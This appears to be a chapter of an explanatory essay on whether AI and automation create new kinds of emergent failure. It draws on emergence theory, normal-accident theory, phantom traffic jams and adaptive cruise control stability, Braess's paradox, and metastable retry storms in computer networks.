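# Emergent failures in systems of people, machines and AI: new kinds or familiar ones?

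## What emergence is and what would count as a new kind of failure

A seat-reservation system can stop permanently even though all its programs and hardware work. This can happen when one program locks the payment record and then waits for the seat record, while another has locked the seat record and is waiting for the payment record. Neither can continue, and testing either program alone would reveal no fault.

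Engineers call this standstill a deadlock, and Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues give it as an example of emergent behaviour in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that comes from the interaction of its parts and is not visible in any part alone. Much of it is harmless or useful. Birds form flocks without a leader, and markets arrive at prices that nobody set. But traffic, markets and computer networks have also long had failures that arise in the same way. AI systems now drive cars, trade shares, set prices and change software, often alongside one another. It is an open question whether they bring new kinds of emergent failure or only more of the known ones.

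A failure mode is a way a part or a system can fail, described by its causal steps. In computer systems, the familiar failure modes are those of individual parts, such as a server that crashes, slows down or sends false messages. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), a paper on self-sustaining overloads, contrasts these with failures that feedback loops sustain across components that each work correctly. A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns to its start and strengthens the first change (positive feedback) or weakens it (negative feedback). Such loops are common in complex adaptive systems, which have many parts that change their behaviour in response to one another, as drivers and traders do. In a sociotechnical system, people, organisations and machines depend on one another to do a job together. A failure in a hospital, for example, can spread through the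 staff rota as well as through a cable.

### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers use "emergence" for two different ideas, and David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, warns against confusing them. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from the truths about the level below. Weak emergence is a much less demanding condition, which Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, defines for a system S of many small parts. Let D be the rule by which the states of those parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state P of S is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive P from D and the external conditions of S, but only by simulation. The external conditions are the starting state, any later input from outside, and any chance events. To simulate is to apply D one step at a time. No formula gives the later state directly, so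 predicting further ahead takes more work.

Bedau illustrates this with the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a moment before; a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. Some patterns are easy to foresee. A square block of four cells never changes, and the five-cell "glider" moves one cell diagonally every four steps for as long as nothing is in its way. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, behaves quite differently: it swells and throws off debris and gliders, and after 150 steps it is still growing irregularly. Will it grow for ever? The rules contain the answer, but the only known way to get it out is to run them. (It stops growing after 1,103 steps.)

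Engineers do not need the concept of strong emergence. In the version Bedau criticises, a whole acts on its parts through a causal power that does not come from them, which Bedau finds "uncomfortably like magic". Bedau also found little science behind the idea, because the philosophers who defended it kept citing the same papers, most about twenty-five years old, by two scientists. In a designed system, the parts, their rules and their inputs determine what happens, so anyone with a complete enough record could in principle replay a failure. Kopetz and colleagues take this view of networks of computer-controlled machines. They write that emergent behaviour in these networks is explainable in principle but often not in practice, because nobody knows the full extent of the system, the exact timing of its messages or the hidden channels between its parts. People make failures even harder to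 explain, since no one can write down the rule by which a driver brakes or a trader sells. These are still ordinary gaps in knowledge, which better data can reduce.

Even weak emergence makes testing harder. If P can be found only by simulation, testing the parts one by one will not reveal it, and somebody has to run the whole system or a faithful model of it.

### Patterns that recur in software

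In 2006 the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul brought the idea to software engineers in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*. Mogul calls the behaviour of complex systems emergent when it is unexpected and "not easily predictable from the behavior of their components". The word "easily" makes this looser than Bedau's definition, because what is easy depends on who is predicting. Mogul's practical aim was to catalogue how large systems misbehave and the usual causes, and then to develop methods to detect, predict and repair the misbehaviour. The catalogue of misbehaviour has seven patterns.

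- Thrashing: a computer that is short of memory spends most of its time moving data to and from its disk and hardly any on its work.
- Unwanted synchronisation: routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks, fall into step through the messages they exchange and overload the network together, an effect that Floyd and Jacobson modelled, as *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* recounts.
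- Unwanted oscillation: when Chang, Govindan and Heidemann tested how three commercial routers respond to very large routing tables, the table in some of them grew and shrank by turns, which could set off failures elsewhere.
- Deadlock: the two reservation programs each hold what the other needs.
- Livelock: two programs back off to let each other through, try again at the same instant, and repeat this without end. *The Singularity Theory of Concurrent Programs* (2025) describes the general case as processes that stay active and make no meaningful progress.
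- Phase change: a service answers promptly as its load rises, until a few more requests bring it almost to a halt.
- Chaos: two runs of the same system differ only in the arrival time of one message, and drift apart until they have nothing in common.

Chaos differs from the other patterns because it depends on tiny differences at the start. A system can fall into thrashing or synchronisation from a wide range of starting points and then stay there. Because these patterns recur, engineers can recognise them and compare any failure that looks new with known mechanisms.

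### Is emergence only ignorance?

The most thorough sceptic is Rushby, a specialist in verifying safety-critical systems, who suspects in *On Emergent Misbehavior* that the word emergence is "more glitter than substance". Rushby calls a property of the whole "resultant" if it follows straightforwardly from the parts, and holds that emergent properties become resultant once someone learns how to explain them. For example, traffic jams look emergent in a model where cars pass one another freely, but a model produces them if fast cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake slow ones and have to brake.

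Rushby gives two ways a system can fail even when engineers have verified all its components and the design that joins them. One is an unanticipated requirement. The engineers proved that the system has properties P, Q and R, but it fails because it lacks a property S that nobody thought to require. S may be hard to think of because it can't be expressed in the terms used to describe the parts. For example, "collision" is an important concept in describing how a car behaves, but it has no meaning in a description of the brakes alone.

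The other way is an unanticipated interaction, and here Rushby uses the notation of formal proof. Write A‖B ⊢ P for "A and B, running together, guarantee P". The engineers prove

A‖B ⊢ P and A‖C ⊢ Q,

and then they run all three components together and find that

A‖B‖C ⊬ P.

Some behaviour of C, perhaps one of its failures, has affected the exchange between A and B, so P is lost even though all three still do what they should. LibreTexts' *War Stories*, a collection of surprises in network design, describes such a case. A network passed each broadcast message up to the root of a tree, and the root sent it back down to everyone. When someone unplugged a cable, the open end reflected a message, and the reflection looked like a new broadcast on its way up. The network kept sending it to the root and back down as fast as it could, without end. The rule for broadcasts and the physics of cables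 belong to different layers of the design, and an engineer working on one has little reason to think about the other.

Rushby concludes that all such surprises result from ignorance of the requirements, of what each component can do or of how the components interact. One reply, from Bedau, is that the need to simulate does not depend on what anyone knows, because even a calculator of superhuman speed would have to go through every step. Philosophers dispute whether this reply works. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* cites an objection by Wilson (2013) that a definition based on what we cannot derive describes our knowledge rather than the world.

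Kopetz and colleagues avoid that dispute by leaving derivation out of their definition. They call a phenomenon emergent if the concepts needed to explain it cannot be found among the isolated parts. A reservation program running alone has nothing that corresponds to waiting forever for another program, so deadlock is emergent by this definition, and it remains so now that it can be explained. Early users of computers that ran several programs at once saw their machines halt now and then and could not say why. A full explanation appeared around 1970, and computing students now learn the standard remedies.

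Rushby's account is the more useful of the two for preventing the next accident, because engineers can use it to decide where to look. But it can mislead when the question is whether a failure is new. If "emergent" means "not yet explained", every fresh failure seems novel until someone explains it. Deadlock was once a mystery and later became a textbook exercise, though its mechanism stayed the same. Because surprise depends on the observer, a claim of novelty has to rest on a comparison with what earlier systems did.

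A blunter objection is that these are just bugs. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, a thread in which students at Brown University assessed Mogul's paper, accepted ants and drivers as examples, since each acts without a view of the whole. But Gomez argued that software has an author, and that an author who fails to foresee what a program will do has written a faulty one. Another student in the thread added that the category would keep moving as programmers learned to avoid old mistakes. The objection is fair for a program that one team wrote from end to end. It is much weaker where the system has no author at all, as on a public road or a stock exchange, or where the parts have different owners. Kopetz and colleagues point out that most large systems of this type include old or bought-in components that the builders know very little about.

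### Which loops matter

Emergence covers everything from the working of a clock to the origin of life, but only part of that range is relevant to a study of failures. *Types and Forms of Emergence* (Fromm, 2005) classifies emergence by the feedback from the whole to its parts, and later writers still use this classification.

| Type | Feedback from whole to parts | Can one predict it? | Example |
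|---|---|---|---|
| I, simple | None | Yes | A watch shows the time |
| II, weak | Negative (stable) or positive (unstable) | In principle, though not in every detail | Prices under supply and demand (stable); fads (unstable) |
| III, multiple | Positive and negative together, sometimes with learning | No, or the behaviour is chaotic | Stock-market bubbles |
| IV, strong | All of the above, and between different systems | Not even in principle | The origin of life |

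Many failures belong to the unstable form of type II. Kopetz and colleagues describe one in a factory, where a single serious fault sets off hundreds of alarms at once. The messages crowd the network and arrive late. When the senders get no acknowledgement in time, they send the messages again, which causes more delays until the network collapses. Each sender follows a rule that is sensible on an ordinary day, when alarms are rare.

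Type III adds negative feedback that acts more slowly than the positive feedback. In Fromm's account of a bubble, investors buy because others are buying, and the price rises until it starts to put buyers off. When the price falls, the decline first frightens some investors away and then attracts others who see a bargain.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, apply these types to AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions in pursuit of a goal with little step-by-step human direction. They treat unstable type II loops as a likely source of harm to whole systems and describe type III as a combination of type II loops. They set type IV aside because they know of no group of software agents that shows it. They also call feedback necessary but not sufficient for emergence. This is hard to reconcile with Fromm's type I, which he counts as emergence although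 it has no feedback from the whole, but the disagreement is over the word and makes little difference to the study of accidents. Their point that feedback is not sufficient does matter, because an analyst who finds a loop in a design has reason to investigate it but still has to show that it can run away.

### Tight coupling, interactive complexity and "normal" accidents

Some systems with loops run for decades without harm. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that two properties determine which systems turn small troubles into disasters. Tight coupling is a lack of slack, so that trouble in one part reaches others before anyone can step in. Interactive complexity means that parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Perrow developed the theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues summarise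 the accident in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* as a small local problem that combined with operators' mistaken picture of the plant and grew quickly into a crisis. When both properties are high, people have neither the time nor the understanding to contain an incident. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal", meaning that the structure of the system makes them inevitable.

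Perrow also argued that adding spare parts and safety devices can backfire, because they make the system more complex and its users bolder. The Space Shuttle *Challenger* had two rubber seals, called O-rings, where one might have been enough. Having a second ring reassured the people who decided to launch in cold weather, but when the primary ring failed, it led the second to fail too. Spare parts protect against independent failures but do little against common-cause failures, in which several parts fail together because they share a weakness.

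Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations and replied to Perrow that the right habits can prevent the accidents he thought inevitable. Karl Weick and colleagues later named five such habits: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, close attention to operations, commitment to resilience, and deference to experience. On this view, front-line staff need the freedom to depart from a foolish rule in a crisis.

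Leveson and colleagues, mostly engineers, think both Perrow and the reliability researchers misclassified the systems they studied. Perrow put whole industries on a chart, with aircraft and nuclear weapons in the dangerous corner and manufacturing in the safe one. But commercial flying turned out to be remarkably safe, no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident, and oil refineries, which count as manufacturing, have a high accident rate. Perrow had admitted in a footnote that his ratings might be circular, with the degree of coupling inferred from a rough idea of how often accidents occurred. The reliability researchers thought air traffic control was a tightly coupled system that good habits had made safe. Leveson and colleagues say it is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors with few links between them and kept aircraft far enough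 apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time.

The accident rates are weaker evidence against Perrow than they seem, because an inevitable accident can still be rare. The objection to his classification of industries is stronger, because coupling and complexity are properties of a particular design, and two power plants or two trading systems can differ widely in both. Leveson and colleagues credit the two properties as a substantial contribution but drop the classification of industries, which seems the right way to use Perrow. The useful questions about an accident are then how much slack the design had and which of its interactions the operators could see.

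Rushby reaches much the same diagnosis and lists a remedy clearly relevant to AI, which is to give the components more autonomy so that they pursue goals and adapt, perhaps with the help of machine learning. Rushby's slides also include a warning that intelligent components may act in ways that frustrate the goals of the whole system. Rushby's example is the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

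### Three tests of novelty

Someone who calls a failure "new" may mean that its mechanism is new, that it is faster or larger than earlier failures, or that nobody could have predicted it. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a failure without the others being true.

Under the test of mechanism, a failure is new if it runs through a causal loop that no earlier system has shown. The result depends on how finely one describes the loop. If "positive feedback" is enough of a description, no failure has been new for centuries, whereas every failure is new if the description includes the brand of the computer. A workable description states what each step does to the next and leaves out what the parts are made of. For example, "delay causes repeated requests, and repeated requests cause more delay" describes both the factory alarms and a telephone exchange full of impatient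 callers.

A failure passes the test of conditions if a known mechanism now operates at a speed, scale or degree of correlation not seen before. This is a weaker claim to novelty, though it may matter as much to the people in charge. For example, if an overload builds up in a second rather than an hour, they have no time to make a telephone call.

The test of method is whether an established risk method, properly applied, would have missed the failure. One such method is hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, carried out before an accident. The method must be properly applied because a danger that nobody looked for is not evidence against the method.

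An invented case shows how the answers can differ. Three hundred supermarket chains hand their ordering to AI agents that all run on the same model. One morning a false report of a failed rice harvest appears, and within a minute every agent doubles its rice order. The wholesalers run out, which the agents take as confirmation of the report, so they order more.

The case fails the test of mechanism because many shopping panics have worked the same way. Shoppers who fear a shortage buy more, their purchases cause a shortage, and the shortage confirms their fear. The case does pass the test of conditions, because three hundred human buyers would have read the report at different hours, and some would have doubted it.

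The test of method is harder to settle, because the same method can catch the failure when applied to the whole market and miss it when applied to a single firm. An analyst at a wholesaler could have worked out on paper what would happen if every customer doubled its order on the same day. But suppose that each chain keeps its choice of model secret and carefully examines only its own ordering. One chain's double order harms nobody, so all three hundred chains would find nothing wrong. We therefore can't judge the method without specifying which system the analyst examined.

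## Road traffic: jams without a cause and shortcuts that slow everyone

Cars on a busy motorway sometimes slow to a crawl for a few minutes and then speed up again, with no accident, junction or roadworks ahead. Traffic researchers call this a phantom jam. It travels backwards along the road because cars leave it at the front while others join at the back. *Statistical Physics of Vehicular Traffic and Some Related Systems* cites direct evidence from Treiterer, who followed individual cars through a series of aerial photographs and found a jam that formed in flowing traffic and later dissolved, both for no obvious reason.

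Such a jam can start when one driver slows by 2 km/h. The driver behind reacts a moment late, so the gap between them shrinks, and to restore it the second driver has to slow by more than the first did, say by 2.2 km/h. The third driver has to slow by slightly more again. If each driver amplifies the slowdown by 10%, the twentieth follower slows by 2 × 1.1²⁰ km/h, or about 13 km/h. In traffic moving at 50 km/h, the thirty-fifth follower has to stop. If each driver passed on only 90% of the slowdown, the twentieth follower would slow by about a quarter of a km/h and probably not notice.

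Engineers call a line of cars string stable if no follower amplifies the speed change ahead of it at any frequency. Suppose the speed of the car in front rises and falls regularly with frequency ω, and let G(ω) be the size of the follower's speed swing divided by the size of the swing ahead. The condition is then

G(ω) ≤ 1 for every ω.

The condition has to hold at every frequency because a car may damp fast fluctuations in speed and still amplify slow ones. Real braking mixes many frequencies, and in a long line of cars the ones that grow eventually dominate.

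### Jams on a circular track

In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues showed that a traffic jam can form without a bottleneck. Some traffic engineers had doubted that these "phantom jams" exist, arguing that if a jam seemed to have no cause, nobody had looked far enough up the road for the bottleneck. The researchers spaced 22 cars evenly around a circular track with no bottlenecks and a circumference of 230 metres, and asked the drivers to go steadily at 30 km/h. Tiny differences in speed grew until some cars had to stop, and the jam then moved backwards round the circle at the same speed as jams on real motorways. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) reports a delay of roughly ten minutes before the jam formed.

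The experiment shows that a jam can form without a bottleneck once the cars are dense enough, but not how many motorway jams start this way. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, point out that cars in the circular experiments drove at under 30 mph and produced about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as on real roads. Lane changes, which are impossible on a single-lane circle, are a well-documented trigger on motorways. The two explanations are compatible, since a merging lorry can cause the first drop in speed and the cars behind it can amplify that drop.

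### What cruise control does to the wave

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it when necessary to hold a chosen gap from the car in front. It takes over the part of driving that creates phantom jams, so it could cure them or make them worse. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven models from the 2018 model year, made by two manufacturers. They drove more than 1,200 miles with each test car following a leader that changed speed on a schedule. Because they could not see the manufacturers' code, they fitted a standard model to the measurements:

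acceleration = k₁(s − η − Tv) + k₂(u − v).

Here s is the gap, η the gap at a standstill, T the time gap that the system tries to keep, v the car's own speed and u the speed of the car ahead. The number k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects a wrong gap, and k₂ how strongly it responds to a difference in speed. The full model also includes a sensor delay. Without the delay, the amplification works out as

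G(ω)² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁T + k₂)²ω²),

and this stays at or below 1 for every ω only if

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2.

A longer time gap and a stronger response to speed differences therefore both make the line of cars more stable. Gunter and colleagues fitted the model to each car at its shortest and longest following distances. Their fitted values give a left-hand side of about 0.3 to 0.9, far below the required 2, and the sensor delay makes the condition even harder to meet. Their own analysis included the delay and found all seven cars string unstable at both settings.

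They tested the result on the road with eight cars in a row. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph, and seven identical cars followed with their cruise control at its shortest following setting. Each braked harder than the one before, so the 6 mph dip had grown to 25 mph by the last car, an average increase of about 23% per follower. The last car fell below the minimum speed for its cruise control, which switched off and left the driver to take over. The fitted model had predicted a dip of only 21 mph.

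But a "string unstable" line of cars can still damp some disturbances. In an earlier test of a 2015 electric car, *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) also found instability, yet their simulated lines of moderate length damped some disturbances. Neither study compared cruise control with human drivers, who are string unstable too, although that comparison matters most to other road users. According to the paper on the seven cars, cruise control may still amplify waves less than people do.

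Later work has not settled whether adaptive cruise control helps. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) reviews conflicting experiments and reports that short time gaps led to instability while longer ones promoted stability. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) still lists the string instability of commercial systems as a problem for further research. Better designs exist, at least in simulation. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) simulates one on a standard test cycle of aggressive driving. The disturbance grew down the line of cars with a time gap of 0.2 seconds but not with 0.5 seconds. It grew sharply under the conventional controller used for comparison. Short gaps fit more cars on the road, so designers are under some pressure to choose the less stable setting.

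### One car that calms the rest

If ordinary following feeds a wave, a car that follows differently might stop it. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, rebuilt the 260-metre circular track with 21 or 22 cars, including one whose speed a computer could control. In the first run, a wave appeared after 79 seconds. At 126 seconds the researchers switched on the controller, which holds a target speed close to the traffic's average and goes slower only when safety requires it. The controlled car let a gap open when the car ahead sped off. When the car ahead braked, the gap absorbed the difference in speed, so the cars behind had little to react to.

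The researchers raised the target speed in steps. At 7.5 metres per second (27 km/h), the standard deviation of speed was 81% lower than during the wave, fuel use was 42.5% lower, and the track carried 14% more cars per hour. At 8 metres per second, the controlled car kept catching up with slower traffic and having to slow down, and the wave came back. Raising the target speed by half a metre per second made the same controller cause waves instead of damping them.

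A person could also smooth the traffic without a computer. In a second run, a trained driver tried to hold 14 and later 16 mph by watching the speedometer, and the standard deviation of speed fell by half. The experiment's design probably made all these results look better. The researchers told the other drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they would not smooth the wave themselves. This isolated the effect of the controlled car, but it also made the uncontrolled traffic jerkier than it might otherwise have been. There was also only one lane, so nobody could cut into the gap.

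The CIRCLES consortium, a group of American universities, tested the idea on a public motorway. According to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*, the trial ran from 14 to 18 November 2022 on Interstate 24 near Nashville, with 100 specially equipped cars. The project's final report, *CIRCLES*, estimates that they made up a little over 2% of the traffic around them. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes a control system with two layers. A central program calculated target speeds from live traffic data and sent them to the cars over the mobile network. A second program in each car then overrode the factory cruise control. Some of these programs followed explicit formulas, and others came from reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score.

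Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, measured how one of the hundred cars, a Toyota RAV4 with an explicit controller, affected a single wave. Roadside cameras tracked every vehicle near the RAV4. The variance of speed was 52% lower among the cars up to 400 metres behind it than among those up to 1,400 metres ahead. In a lane with no controlled car, the wave passed through the whole stretch.

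But oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the RAV4, and over the full 1,400 metres behind it the variance was 5% higher than ahead. The paper's introduction reports the halving for the whole 1,400 metres, but its table does not support this. The test is good evidence that a car can absorb a wave in open traffic, though it comes from one car on one morning.

Hayat and colleagues also had to guard against a feedback loop inside the controller. Several times during the trial, the front sensor stopped detecting the car ahead, which can happen on a bend or a hill. A controller that keeps using the last speed it measured can settle at a speed slower than the traffic. The gap then grows beyond the radar's range, so the radar can't provide the reading that would correct the error. The engineers broke the loop by having the program gradually increase its estimate of the gap, which made the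 car speed up until the radar detected the car ahead again.

For the cars with learned controllers, Ji and colleagues list two results from *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024). The cut in carbon dioxide was 35% in simulation and 12–16% from field data. Ji and colleagues also give a reason to expect a smaller cut on the road. Smoothing a wave can take a gap of up to 320 metres, and most studies assume that a car can keep such a gap. In field experiments, other drivers moved into it or tailgated the car that was holding it open.

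They therefore estimated how much a realistic gap could cut emissions. From nine weeks of camera data on the same motorway, they reconstructed more than 500,000 trips. For each one, they computed the smoothest possible drive that took the same time and never fell more than 0.1 miles (160 metres) behind the real car. Passenger cars would have emitted 10–14% less carbon dioxide, depending on the lane. Even 32 metres of extra gap would have cut emissions by 6–11%. These figures are closer to upper limits than to forecasts, because the calculation uses the whole trip in advance, while a real controller has to predict what the traffic will do next. Smoothing also helps least when the jam is worst. On a day when an incident had closed several lanes, the possible reduction fell to 2.5%.

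### Braess's paradox

Phantom jams come from how drivers follow one another. Drivers' choice of routes can also slow traffic, even if everyone drives smoothly and knows every travel time. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can make every journey take longer.

In the standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning through either town A or town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes n/100 minutes when n drivers use it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes. The two routes are equally good, so 2,000 drivers take each, and every trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

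Now the council opens a link from A to B that takes practically no time to drive. The first driver to try Start–A–B–End uses both narrow roads and arrives in about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes even with all 4,000 drivers on it, and a wide one always takes 45, so each driver does better to use both narrow roads whatever the rest do. When all of them have switched, the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Going back to an old route would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so no driver gains by it. The link has added 15 minutes to each driver's trip, or 1,000 hours a morning in total.

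Traffic here settles into a steady but bad pattern, with no growing wave. Whether the link helps depends on the number of drivers. With 2,000 drivers, it would cut the trip from 55 minutes to 40, and it does harm only above 3,000. This makes the paradox hard to spot in a real road network, since a road that helps in August may do harm in October if traffic increases.

### Do navigation apps make it worse?

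Drivers have to know about a shortcut before they can overload it. Suppose only drivers with a navigation app learn of the link, and the rest keep splitting equally between the two old routes. If x drivers have the app, their trip takes 40 + x/100 minutes and everyone else's takes 65 + x/200 minutes.

| Drivers with the app | Trip with the app (minutes) | Trip without it (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
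|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,500 | 65 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

The early users save a lot of time but add some delay for everyone else. Beyond 2,500 users, even those with the app are slower than before the link opened. Yet at every stage, a driver without the app would save time by installing it. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (2016) studies this effect in general networks and shows that drivers who learn of additional roads can end up with longer journeys.

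An app could in principle prevent the harm by sending only some of its users over the link. The best number is 500, but the average trip would then be only 19 seconds shorter than with no link. Each of the other 3,500 drivers could save more than 20 minutes by ignoring the advice and taking the link. Companies that compete to find their users the fastest route have little reason to give such advice.

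Braess' paradox can occur in simulations even when drivers, like real ones, lack perfect information. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) simulated individual vehicles that queue and block one another. The paradox appeared both when drivers relied on their own past trips and when they used information like that from a navigation app.

Evidence from real roads is much weaker. People have used the paradox to explain why traffic improved in some places after a major road closed, but a closure may also persuade some people not to drive, which would improve traffic without any paradox. Apps also help drivers, for instance by steering them away from a crash that would otherwise hold them up. To separate these effects, researchers would need a city to switch its apps off in some weeks and on in others while demand stayed the same. Until then, the case that apps push traffic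 towards Braess's outcome rests on theory and simulation. The theory is sound, but it doesn't establish how many real networks have the layout and amount of traffic that produce the paradox.

### An old instability under new control

Adaptive cruise control does not create a new kind of jam, because the mechanism is the same whether a person or a computer controls the speed. A car that reacts late has to brake harder, and the car behind it has to brake harder still. Automation changes the delay, the time gap between cars and the strength of each response, which determine whether a drop in speed grows or shrinks as it passes back through traffic. Navigation apps do not create a new kind of failure either, since Braess described how a shortcut can slow everyone decades before the apps existed.

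Cruise control has a better claim under the test of conditions, because cars with the same system behave alike. Human drivers differ, and a patient one can damp a wave by accident, much as Stern and colleagues' trained driver did on purpose. Cars of the same model with the same software and settings all amplify the same frequencies, so no car in a line of them will damp a wave at those frequencies. Such lines may be uncommon on real roads, because traffic mixes many makes and many drivers leave the system off. Shared software matters more in driverless fleets, where one company runs every car. It can also help, because a manufacturer that finds a steadier setting may be able to send it to every car it has sold.

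Under the test of method, the answer depends on what the engineers examine, as it did with the supermarkets' rice orders. Each car in Gunter and colleagues' line followed its leader as its makers intended, and checking only whether one car keeps a safe distance would have revealed no fault. Engineers can find the fault easily with string stability analysis. One car following one leader on a quiet road gives a manufacturer enough data to estimate G(ω) before the model goes on sale.

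## Computer networks: outages that outlast their trigger

In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California and the university campus 400 yards away fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. This was the first of a series of "congestion collapses" on the early internet. Van Jacobson, a network researcher at the laboratory, investigated with Mike Karels of the university and explained the cause in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988).

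The internet carries data in small packets. The receiving computer confirms each packet, and if no confirmation arrives within a time limit, the sender sends it again. The limit suggested in the standard of the time was twice the average round-trip time, which was long enough only when the network ran at 30% of its capacity or less. On a busier network, round-trip times varied so much that senders repeated packets that were merely late. The copies caused further delays, which led to more copies, the same loop as in the factory alarms.

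Jacobson's remedy is based on the principle that once data is flowing steadily, a sender should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. To reach a steady flow, a connection starts with one packet in transit and adds another for each confirmation, so the number doubles with every round trip. In a test, a connection without this "slow start" wasted 65% of the available capacity on repeats and sent some of the data five times, while a connection with it wasted none. Jacobson also made the time limit depend on how much round-trip times vary, and lengthened it exponentially after each failed attempt, a rule engineers call exponential backoff.

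Senders also need a rule for a network that is already congested. Jacobson modelled the load in successive short intervals as

Lᵢ = N + γLᵢ₋₁,

where N is the new traffic and γLᵢ₋₁ is what remains from the interval before, including the repeats it caused. If γ is greater than 1, the queues grow exponentially, and senders have to cut back at least as fast. Each sender therefore halves its number of packets in transit when one goes missing, and afterwards raises it by only one per round trip. The internet still uses this solution, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*. Some later designs also respond to growing delay, which Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes as an early sign of congestion.

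### Why a retry storm does not stop

Engineers now use the term "metastable failure" for an overload that a feedback loop keeps going after the trigger has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues introduced the term in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). The most common form of this failure is a retry storm.

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. A backup job then takes half its capacity for a minute. The queue grows by 300 requests a second, and soon the wait is longer than the users' software allows, so the software sends the requests again. If it tries each one four times, the load rises to 4 × 800 = 3,200 a second. When the backup job ends, the server's capacity returns to 1,000, but 3,200 requests a second keep arriving. By the time the server reaches a request, the user's software has stopped waiting and sent another copy, so the server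 stays fully busy while almost nobody gets an answer in time.

Demand now has to fall a long way. If users make d requests a second and each takes four attempts, the load is 4d, so the server is certain to catch up only if 4d < 1,000, which means that d must be below 250. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give the general rule:

C_stable = C / (w_L × w_C).

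Here C is the normal capacity, w_L is the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. In the example, w_L is 4 and w_C is 1. Below 250 requests a second, the server recovers from any temporary trigger. Between 250 and 1,000 it is "vulnerable", meaning that it works normally until a trigger is big enough and lasts long enough to start a storm. To be sure of ending the storm, the operators would have to turn away more than two thirds of the usual 800 requests a second or more than triple the capacity. They could also allow fewer retries, since one retry instead of three would raise the safe limit to 500.

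Companies run their systems in the vulnerable range because it is much cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database, ten times what it can handle. The requests time out, so no answers come back to refill the cache. This loop keeps capacity at a tenth of its normal level without adding load. The same arithmetic applies to requests that wait for people, such as those from stuck driverless cars to their human helpers.

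### Twenty-two failures at eleven organisations

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. They added one from inside Twitter, where two of them worked. The 22 cases came from 11 organisations and included at least 4 of the 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, but one at IBM lasted more than three days.

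Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and about 35% of the incidents involved a spike in demand. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. In over 55% of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by refusing requests. Undoing a faulty change, often the first thing they try, does not end the failure once the loop is running.

In the Twitter case, long queues filled the computer's memory, so the program that clears out unused data had to work harder. This slowed the jobs and made the queues even longer. A load test on a busy day started this loop, and the share of successful jobs kept falling until engineers had removed enough load. A database cluster at another company was using only 10–30% of its capacity when it was hit by a severe trigger and a flood of retries. It recovered without help once the trigger was gone, as expected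 from the rule for C_stable.

The survey shows that the pattern recurs in very different systems, but not what share of all outages are metastable, because companies tend to publish reports on severe failures. In several cases, the researchers also had to infer the loop from an incomplete description.

### Finding the tipping point in advance

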